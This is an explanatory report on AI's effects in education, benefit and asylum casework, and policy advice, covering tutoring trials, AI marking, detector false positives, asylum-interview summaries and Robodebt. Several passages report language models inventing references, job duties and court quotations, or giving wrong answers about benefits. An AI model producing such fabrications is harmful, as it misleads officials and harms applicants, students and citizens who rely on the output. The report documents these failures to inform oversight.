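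Another plausible explanation is that students working at home stop early when the chatbot saves them time. Contractor and Reyes distinguish how long students study from how much they learn in a given time, and their experiment mainly measured the second. Stopping early could explain how the same chatbot might raise scores in a supervised session but lower them when students use it for homework, as the ALEKS records suggest.

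A tutor's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. Students should easily learn more from an hour of AI tutoring than from an hour of unrelated videos, whereas the Hamilton County tutor was compared with software that already gave feedback and worked solutions. This probably accounts for some of the differences in effect size, but it cannot explain why some students who used AI did worse than those who had none.

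The value of supervision is still largely unknown. The LearnLM trial had no group that received unvetted AI messages, so it did not measure what the human tutors added. The Harvard and GRE results suggest that vetting every message is not essential for university students, but younger pupils may need more supervision, at least to stop an AI tutor that keeps asking questions after they have had enough. AI can also assist human tutors. In a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to tutors during a chat, tutors with the tool were 10 percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, according to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*.

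Motivation may matter too. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, while Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of their scores. Rewards combined with feedback made people more careful with AI advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so the difference in incentives could have influenced how students used the chatbot. None of the learning trials discussed here tested this.

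Better models have not clearly changed how AI tutors affect learning. A review of trials in universities, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable difference in outcomes between model versions, perhaps because older models could already do most course exercises. Liu and colleagues' participants got accurate answers from GPT-5 but still did worse when they worked without it.

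The timing of the test does not explain why students gained in some cases and lost in others, since both results appear on immediate tests and the Middlebury gain lasted a week. Very little is known about longer-term effects. The two-year Khanmigo trial is the longest of these experiments, but its pupils used the AI too little for the trial to show what years of heavy use would do.

Schools can choose a tutor that gives hints, but they have little control over the ordinary chatbot on a pupil's phone. A teacher who relies on homework marks may be slow to notice the damage. In the ALEKS records, answers to word problems got better on unsupervised tests in the same years that they got worse on supervised ones.

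## Teaching, marking and misconduct findings

Teachers also take advice from AI when they prepare lessons, mark work and judge whether a pupil wrote an essay. When the advice is wrong, the harm usually falls on the pupil, who may not know that the teacher used AI.

### Lessons prepared with AI

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, released June 2026) reports a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. For ten weeks, a randomly chosen group of teachers had an assistant built on GPT-4o and customised to the national curriculum. The other teachers carried on as usual and could still use other AI tools, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*.

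The researchers measured engagement by asking students how enjoyable, interesting and important each course was, and measured learning with standardised exams that the teachers did not mark. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials teachers made.

Students whose teachers had the assistant reported motivation 0.11 standard deviations lower, enough to move the median student to about the 46th percentile. Average exam scores did not change. But among students of weaker teachers, exam scores fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183, according to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm.

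Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. The usage records fit this, since about two-thirds of conversations were requests for teaching materials and the median conversation had only two prompts. But the trial identified "weaker" teachers by their students' earlier marks, so the label could include good teachers with struggling classes, and those classes may suffer more from generic material. Kirschner notes that the exams also had a ceiling, which could have hidden changes among the highest-scoring students.

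The result goes against the hope that AI can make up for scarce expertise. In the OECD evidence, however, inexperienced tutors gained most from AI support. Perhaps help with one pupil's difficulty is easier to use well than a finished set of lecture notes, but neither study tested this.

### From rubric to suggested mark

The EU's AI Act classes marking with a language model as a high-risk use. The process usually starts with a rubric that lists what earns marks, such as one mark for naming a cause of the French Revolution and two for explaining it. Software sends the rubric, the question and the pupil's answer to the model, which returns a mark and often some comments. The teacher then accepts or changes them.

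Language models can mark some structured exams well. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 171 combinations of model and instructions on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. The best combination had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human markers differed by 2.61. But a university would first have to find that combination, and telling a model to act as a harsh marker could make its results much worse. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent's marks for handwritten exams correlated with a human's at 0.97 but were on average 0.68 points higher. A difference that small matters mainly to students near a grade boundary.

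Essays are harder to mark. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best single model's marks had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers don't always agree closely with each other either. One older study of psychology degrees found correlations between first and second markers as low as 0.47 on compulsory units, though others reached 0.93.

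All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. When human marks differed by ten points, the models' marks typically differed by only two and a half to three. Work that humans had marked below 50 received 11.6 points too many on average, and first-class work received 11.9 too few. A second human marker would probably have narrowed the range too, but probably by less than this, because an extreme mark is only sometimes one marker's mistake. Asking several models did not solve the problem, because all three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent.

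Giving the models the full rubric helped none of them, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Telling them how marks were usually distributed at that university reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a point. England used similar information in August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, when a statistical formula, not a language model, adjusted teachers' grades partly according to each school's past results. After protests, the government abandoned the formula within days.

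A model can look more accurate than it is if it has learned what marks are usual but not how to tell a good essay from a bad one. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI marks for physics essays averaged about 13 points below human marks, even when the models had the marking scheme. Adding five marked examples reduced the gap to about two points, but it also bunched the AI marks more tightly than the human ones.

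### Pupils who write in a second language

Language models may be unfair to these pupils if they give too much weight to surface features of the writing. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, while the combined mark from the three models correlated with 20. Some of that difference comes from averaging the three models' marks, which reduces random variation and makes correlations easier to detect.

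More direct evidence is limited. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) tested scoring models trained on essays that people had marked. The models performed well above the human baseline for agreement, but differences between groups of pupils were larger than expected, and the paper identifies English learners as a particular concern. High overall agreement can therefore hide a problem for a smaller group.

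In a study by the testing organisation ETS, GPT-4o gave Asian American writers lower marks than human raters did, though these writers still had the highest average scores. FutureEd suggests one reason may be that GPT-4o gave only three essays the top mark, while humans gave it to 732. The finding concerns ethnicity, not first language, and many Asian Americans are native English speakers.

### Whether teachers change the mark

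The teacher's review is supposed to catch these errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct a wrong mark. Each saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The researchers had chosen the mark, and it was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others.

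When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, although that estimate was much less precise.

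The larger problem is that much of the error remained under either label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would miss the fair mark by three points, and the average teacher still missed it by about 1.5 points or more. The checklist made this an easy test, but no real pupil's mark was at stake, and the teachers might have taken more care with their own class. They were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI mark work, so scepticism about the technology did not ensure that they corrected its marks.

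Studies of real marking tools differ on how often teachers intervene. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 AI-written comments on short answers. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the comments unchanged, and about half never edited any. But the teachers had already told the software whether each answer was correct, so the AI was mostly explaining their judgement.

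By contrast, instructors in *CoGrader* (2025) changed or overrode about 64% of the scores and comments the tool suggested for project reports. Secondary teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) often ignored or adjusted the scores, which they found inconsistent, but valued the comments more. Teachers may well check scores more carefully than comments because they have to defend scores to pupils and parents. These editing rates don't show whether the teachers changed the right things.

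### Time saved and tired markers

The best reason to use AI for marking is that pupils can get more practice and faster feedback. Education Week (2025) describes a Missouri teacher, Van Otterloo, who used to limit writing assignments because they took so long to mark. With AI, she spends about half as long on feedback and gives pupils more chances to write and revise. *AI Grading for Teachers*, a guide from Maeve, a company that sells AI study tools, cites a Gallup survey which found that American teachers who used AI every week saved an average of 5.9 hours a week. That figure covers all their uses of AI, not just marking.

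Human marking can also change over an evening. By the end of a pile of essays, Van Otterloo might mark more leniently or leave out a comment she would have written 17 papers earlier. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* found that AI marks for short answers were, on average, very close to instructors' marks. It also argues that a model avoids fatigue and favouritism, but its trials did not test this.

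Language models can mark consistently, but this depends on how teachers use them. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, submitting each assignment separately, the degree class stayed the same for between 86.7% and 99.4% of assignments, depending on the model. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier marking in the same conversation can bias later marks, and recommends a new session for each submission. A teacher who pastes thirty essays into one chat may therefore lose much of this consistency. Consistent marks are also not necessarily accurate, since a model could give an excellent essay the same middling mark every time.

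### Software that detects AI writing

About 43% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used AI detectors in 2024–25, according to a poll reported in The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?*. Most detectors look for patterns in the writing, and many measure how easily a language model could have predicted each word, since AI text tends to be predictable. A plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector gives only a label and a score, which nobody can check against a source.

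People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that early AI-text detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The maker of the Turnitin detector later said it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

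The best commercial detectors now produce far fewer false positives. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two of them on applications submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was in use. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The study found no sign of a higher error rate for international applicants. However, applicants to a competitive graduate programme may write quite differently from school pupils.

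Other detectors are still very inaccurate. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available research detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing of the texts raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and cut another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts, but the range is so wide that a school should not assume one detector's accuracy applies to another.

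### When most students are honest

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.8%, a large share of accusations can be false if few students cheat. Suppose 10,000 students each submit a set of essays, and the software flags 0.8% of honest students and 80% of those who had AI write an essay. If 1% of students cheated, it would flag 80 of the 100 cheats and about 79 of the 9,900 honest students, so about half of the accused would be innocent.

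| Students who cheated | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 79 | 50% |
| 10% | 800 | 72 | 8% |
| 56% | 4,480 | 35 | 0.8% |

The last row is based on Isley and colleagues' study, in which 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that AI had probably mostly written, although the programme banned this. Where cheating is that common, a flag from a good detector is strong evidence, but 35 honest students would still face an accusation. Teachers also seldom know how common cheating is in their own class.

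A teacher's instinct is probably no better. When admissions officers judged which essays were AI-written, they scored an AUC of only 0.70, where 0.5 is guesswork. A detector can therefore improve on suspicion alone, but a teacher should still look for independent evidence, such as drafts or the student's ability to explain the work. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*, Pangram claims that its latest version wrongly flags only about one document in 24,000, but both Pangram and Turnitin advise against treating a score as sufficient proof.

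### Accusations and appeals

A student can spend months contesting a false accusation. In October 2023, Marley Stevens of the University of North Georgia received a zero after an AI detector flagged a paper on which she had used Grammarly, a writing checker that the university recommended. The Independent reports that the misconduct and appeals process lasted six months and that she lost a scholarship because of the mark. Published cases mostly involve students who contested the accusation, so they cannot be used to estimate how common false accusations are.

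Internal appeals sometimes overturn misconduct findings. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a final-year student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, but appealed successfully.

A professor at Adelphi University in New York ran Orion Newby's essay through Turnitin, which gave it an AI score of 100%, according to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*. The university found a violation after a hearing and rejected Newby's appeal. Newby went to court, and in early 2026 a judge called those decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason", Newsday reported, and ordered the university to expunge the record.

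American courts have usually been reluctant to overturn findings of academic misconduct, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026). The procedure that Adelphi student Orion Newby used lets a court consider whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, according to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026). Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

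## Government decisions on individual cases

People who need a benefit or a visa are usually less able to challenge a wrong decision than a student whose parents can hire a lawyer. They may have no income while they wait, and the official file may be the only record of what they said. When an AI system helps write that file, officials can repeat its mistakes at every later stage of the case.

### One claim through the office

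In a hypothetical case, a cleaner receives an income-related benefit and her employer pays her every four weeks. Once a year, two paydays fall in the same month, so her income seems to double. When the benefits office asks why, she explains by phone. The office uses a scoring model to rank claims by fraud risk and a language model to summarise calls and draft letters.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What could catch it |
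|---|---|---|
| Intake | The payroll record shows two payments in May but not why | A form that asks how often she gets paid |
| Score and summary | Her risk score jumps, and the summary leaves out her explanation | Links from the summary to the call transcript |
| Caseworker review | The caseworker reads only the score and summary, then stops the benefit | Opening the transcript or asking for payslips |
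| Notice | The letter mentions only "undeclared earnings" | A letter with dates and amounts, which she would recognise |
| Appeal | The panel reads the same summary | The full transcript or her payslips |

The omission from the summary does the most damage, because a high score at least tells the caseworker that something needs explaining.

Appeals correct only the mistakes that people contest. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received, and many people who were wrongly refused one give up. An office that judges its accuracy by the number of successful appeals will therefore underestimate its errors.

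### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefit affair

In two scandals, officials failed to correct mistakes like these for years. Neither involved a language model.

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied on simple arithmetic, spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year and comparing the result with the income they had reported while on benefit. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

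Suppose someone was out of work and on benefit for half the year, then earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 despite truthfully reporting no earnings for 13 fortnights. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the policy researcher Peter Whiteford warned about this flaw in 2017 but thought the government couldn't possibly be averaging incomes this way.

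Under Robodebt, people had to show that they didn't owe a debt, although an agency normally has to show that a debt exists. This could mean finding payslips from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases. A successful appeal helped the person who brought it, but the department kept using the same method for everyone else.

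The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that income averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. Its head, Catherine Holmes, wrote in the preface (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023) that officials had shown little interest in whether the scheme was legal and had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The problem was therefore officials' deference to ministers as well as trust in a computer.

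The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. From 2013, it chose applications to check using a risk-scoring model that considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not learn why the score was high. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019, so appeals before then were unlikely to succeed. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

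Using a language model would have left the Australian arithmetic and the Dutch rules just as unfair. It could also have written each person a polite, well-argued letter about a debt they did not owe, which might have made some people less likely to contest it.

### How officials respond to a score

Experiments give a more complicated picture than the Dutch affair, which suggests that officials simply obey a risk score. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands using a numerical prediction of how well a teacher would perform. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence about the teacher contradicted it.

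In the first experiment, 605 members of the public followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it occurred whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

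The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, and neither tendency appeared. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare-benefit scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may never have shared the public's tendency. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens and doesn't show that officials behave the same way.

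The results on automation bias show only that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, not that they resisted bad advice. The Greek teachers who reviewed wrong marks left much of the error in place, whether the mark supposedly came from a colleague or from AI.

Staff can sometimes catch a tool's errors when they have other information about the case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a scoring tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A caseworker who reads an AI summary instead of those records cannot check the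 summary against them.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

In Britain, a tool built on the language model GPT-4o now summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide the claims. A second tool finds and summarises policy information about the claimant's country.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports small pilots of two tools, one that summarises transcripts and one that searches for information. Officials who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, and the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. When assessors checked a sample of decisions, the share that passed was similar with and without each tool.

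The pilot provides limited reassurance about the summaries because it only shows how officials decided with summaries that had already been checked. Specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evidence on over-reliance is even weaker because it comes from interviews in which officials said the summaries had not influenced them, and people may not notice such influence.

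The Home Office gave the summary tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group's investigation *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries between April and July. If 9% were still faulty, 10,000 summaries would include 900 bad ones, and specialists checking 0.3% of them at random, or 30 summaries, would find about three. Open Rights Group found that the error rate in the actual checks was higher than in the pilot. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so its conclusions deserve some caution, but its figures come from ministers' answers and freedom-of-information responses.

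Specialists make so few checks that the official who decides the claim has to catch nearly all the errors. The Home Office minister said in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer by Norris (2026), that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim because it is only an aid. According to the immigration-law information service EIN, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group counters that both tools create new text and so filter what the official sees. The legal opinion's argument seems stronger because, although officials can still open the transcript, the tool saves time largely by reducing how much of it they read. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, which made checking slower.

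Claimants could catch many errors in AI summaries of their cases because they know what they said, but the Home Office does not tell them when it has used AI to write one. Correcting errors through an appeal is slow. Appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in 2025, according to EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*.

### Following a family's progress

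For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision for so long. They ran Llama 3.1, a small language model that can run offline and so keep families' records private, on 6,031 notes from 100 cases.

The model first summarised each note. It then used the summary to decide whether the family was working on a step in its agreed plan, such as a parent learning to control their anger. One researcher also read and labelled every note, and consulted two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones.

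| Length of case | Agreement with human labels | Irrelevant notes the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Chance would have produced agreement of roughly 50%. The model did worse on the longer cases mainly because it reported work on the plan where there was none. In those cases, new problems such as a criminal charge or drug use had often made the original plan outdated. A supervisor who relied on the labels might think that a family was still working through a plan that no longer fitted its circumstances. The model also missed relevant notes when it did not recognise a hospital's initials or the name of a mental-health form.

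A stronger model would probably avoid some of these errors. Moon and colleagues had also removed all names to protect the families, so the model often could not identify which parent had done what. Other disagreements had no clear answer. One plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. Managers might not count this, because mediation was not the caseworker's job, but frontline staff might. A yes-or-no answer from a language model hides this disagreement. Moon and colleagues did not test whether caseworkers would have followed the model's labels.

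### Chatbots that answer citizens

Some mistakes happen before there is a case. If a chatbot wrongly tells a carer that they don't qualify for a benefit, the carer may never apply, and there will then be no decision to appeal.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models answer such questions. The project, led by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from pages on gov.uk, the British government's website. That number is widely quoted, but seven of the 11 models answered only 7,355 of the questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered only 500.

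Another language model split each answer into separate claims and judged which of them the reference answer supported. The score combines precision p, the share of claims that the reference supports, with recall r, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1:

score = 2pr / (p + r)

If an answer makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and the reference has eight facts, then p is 0.8, r is 1 and the score is 0.89. Without example answers to copy, the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. Their median scores were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96, because most answers were good but a minority were very bad. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions.

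Wrong answers from language models about public services could harm people who rely on them. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that a small Llama model incorrectly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. An open-weight OpenAI model stated that only the guardian of a child who had died could claim Guardian's Allowance, when the payment is for people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

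The scores are only a rough guide. A true claim could count against a model because the short reference answer did not mention it. The judge also seems to have been generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score although its answers contained about 17 more claims than the references, which were about 500 characters long, so the judge must have accepted most of the extra claims. The models answered without web search, which many commercial chatbots now use.

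The government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, draws only on published guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that its accuracy has risen from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and that it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If both figures apply to the same questions, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get a faulty one and 12 get none. The developers assessed their own product, though strictly, and many of the faulty answers were incomplete rather than false. An incomplete answer can still mislead if it omits an exception that applies to the person asking.

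Declining 12% of questions is probably a worthwhile trade-off. Someone who gets no answer can still read the guidance or ring the department, but a confident wrong answer gives them little reason to do either.

### Mistakes that officials make unaided

Some errors that look like AI fabrications are probably human mistakes. In November 2026, Canada's Federal Court sent back a decision to strip a man of his refugee status because the decision quoted a court ruling that does not exist. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the man's lawyer blames carelessness and does not believe AI was involved. The tribunal tells its members not to use AI to write decisions. It had removed the man's status in 2024, so correcting the error took about two years.

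Tribunal staff also have to deal with false material in applicants' claims. Canadian officials say in Western Standard's *Canada's immigration system grapples with rise in AI-generated asylum claims* that some AI-written refugee claims cite court rulings that do not exist, and that AI-written claims are often longer without being stronger. The tribunal is exploring the use of AI to draft summaries and prepare case files. Longer claims will make such summaries more tempting, but a hearing where a member can question the applicant is a better way to test a suspicious story.

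The fairest test would compare error rates in the same office with and without a tool. The Home Office pilot comes closest, and it found no difference once specialists had removed the faulty summaries. A careless caseworker harms the people in their own files, whereas a fault in a shared tool can affect everyone's files, as Robodebt's formula did. But an office can also test a shared tool and correct it for everyone at once, which is much harder with hundreds of caseworkers. To do this, the office must check enough of the output to find the faults, and 0.3% of summaries seems far too few for asylum decisions.

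Some errors will reach the person a decision affects, who can spot them only if the letter gives specific reasons. Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to a McMaster University researcher trained in immunology, partly because of job duties in robotics and electronics that she had never performed. AI had invented the duties, according to Минфин's *Канада отказала научной сотруднице в виде на жительство* (2026), a Russian-language account of a Toronto Star story. The department says that AI only helps officers draft letters and sort data, and that a person must check each document. The officer may have signed the letter without noticing the mistake, but this is conjecture. The researcher could see the error because the letter listed the duties. If it had said only that her experience did not match the job category, she could not have known that the department had judged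 her on duties she had never performed.

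## Policy advice to officials and ministers

The immunologist whom Canada refused permanent residence could spot the false job duties because they described her own career. A minister often asks for a briefing because they don't know the subject, so they may not notice that a cited study doesn't exist or that a sensible alternative is missing.

Suppose a minister asks whether the state should pay for breakfast in every primary school. An official may now use a language model to search for evidence, summarise it, list the options and recommend one. The model can cite studies that don't exist and make mixed findings sound encouraging. It may omit a cheaper scheme for the poorest areas, or base its recommendation on a preference for universal benefits that the minister doesn't share. If other departments use the same model, the minister may hear the same advice several times and mistake it for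 independent agreement.

### References that nobody wrote

A language model can write a reference as it writes any other text, by picking likely tokens. Those tokens can name a researcher who works on the topic, a suitable journal and a recent year, so every part of an invented reference can look right. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o invented about one in five of its references, and a larger share on specialised topics. Connecting a model to a search engine should make it invent fewer references, but it can still misread the documents it finds.

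| Document | Faulty references | Who found them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's welfare review, Australia, 2025 | More than a dozen removed | An academic, then a newspaper | Two corrected versions and a partial refund |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report, US, 2025 | At least 7 of 522 did not exist | Reporters | New references within hours |
| Education Accord, Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | At least 15 of about 450 did not exist | The broadcaster CBC | Co-chairs promised an update |
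| Draft national AI policy, South Africa, 2026 | At least 6 of 67 did not exist | The news site News24 | Minister withdrew the draft |
| Teenage pregnancy grant notices, US, 2026 | 2 of 7 apparently invented, 3 credited to the wrong journal | A lawyer suing the government | Court paused the policy |

The Australian case is the best documented, because the consultancy Deloitte had to explain its errors to the government. Its A$440,000 report reviewed the IT system behind automated welfare penalties. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said the employment department had considered the risks and agreed to its use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. The faulty references arose after the review, when the team gave AI tools its source list and draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in the correct style. Staff checked the output but missed some of the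 errors. Formatting probably seemed too clerical to need the same caution as the code analysis.

A welfare academic noticed the errors and alerted a journalist, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. Tadros and Karp (2025) revealed in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites evidence given to a Senate hearing. In a later apology, franker than its September letter, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the report again in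 February 2026.

The White House commission's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited studies that do not exist, according to Kennard and Manto (2025) in *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*. Reporters from the news outlet NOTUS spent five days going through its references, Gizmodo reported. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them that the paper listed under her name was not real. The Washington Post found that dozens of footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT leaves in references, George writes. Kennard and Manto also reported that the president's press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and would not say whether anyone had used AI.

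Of the seven invented references, the White House replaced five with completely different ones and two with real studies by the same authors. NOTUS could not immediately tell whether the new sources all supported the claims. A reference should record where a claim came from, so if someone can replace it within hours, the claim probably came from somewhere else.

Newfoundland's Education Accord, a ten-year plan for the province's schools and universities, cited a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) reports that the film exists only as a made-up example in a university's citation guide. A model could have learned the citation from the guide, but a person could also have copied it and forgotten to delete it. The education minister told reporters that AI "absolutely" played no part, according to the radio station VOCM (2025).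 The Accord's co-chairs said they could "only assume that it happened with government", according to *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* in The Independent, a Newfoundland news site. The same site found at least four nonexistent references in a C$1.6 million health workforce plan that Deloitte wrote for the province.

The minister also argued that a 3% error rate did not damage the document's credibility. One false footnote doesn't make a sound recommendation wrong, but readers cannot tell which of the other claims have real support without looking up the references.

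### Two cases from 2026

South Africa's draft AI policy went through more senior review than most briefings do. The Cabinet approved it for public comment (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026), and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said his side had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026). Neither the Cabinet nor Malatsi's side caught the draft's invented references, presumably because ministers and their advisers read the proposals and not the bibliography. Malatsi withdrew the draft in April and expects to have a new one by March 2027, so the references have delayed the policy by nearly a year.

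In the American case, a health department required teenage pregnancy programmes to teach "body literacy", which it described as understanding how the healthy body works. By law, three-quarters of the money must go to replicating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The department acknowledged a "near absence" of body-literacy standards nationwide, so the evidence it needed barely existed. A lawyer for the plaintiffs looked up the seven references it offered. One real article that the department might have meant was about infection rates among adults with several partners, but the notice had cited it on adolescents' decisions.

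Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and blocked the policy in August while the case continues. The court also found that several of the policy's terms were probably too vague for applicants to follow (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Cooper did not restore the grants the department had already cancelled (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*).

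Only Deloitte's account of its Australian report confirms exactly how AI caused the errors. Malatsi called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" for the errors in South Africa. People invented and garbled references long before 2022, and these cases don't show how much more often they do so now.

Outsiders found the errors in all five documents after publication. A spot check beforehand would have been more likely to catch them in some documents than in others. Someone who looked up ten of South Africa's 67 sources at random would have had about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the six invented ones. The same check on the American children's health report, which had seven invented sources among 522, would have had only about a 13% chance. Checking that every source exists is tedious but feasible, and software can do much of it. Someone still has to read each source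 to confirm that it supports the claim.

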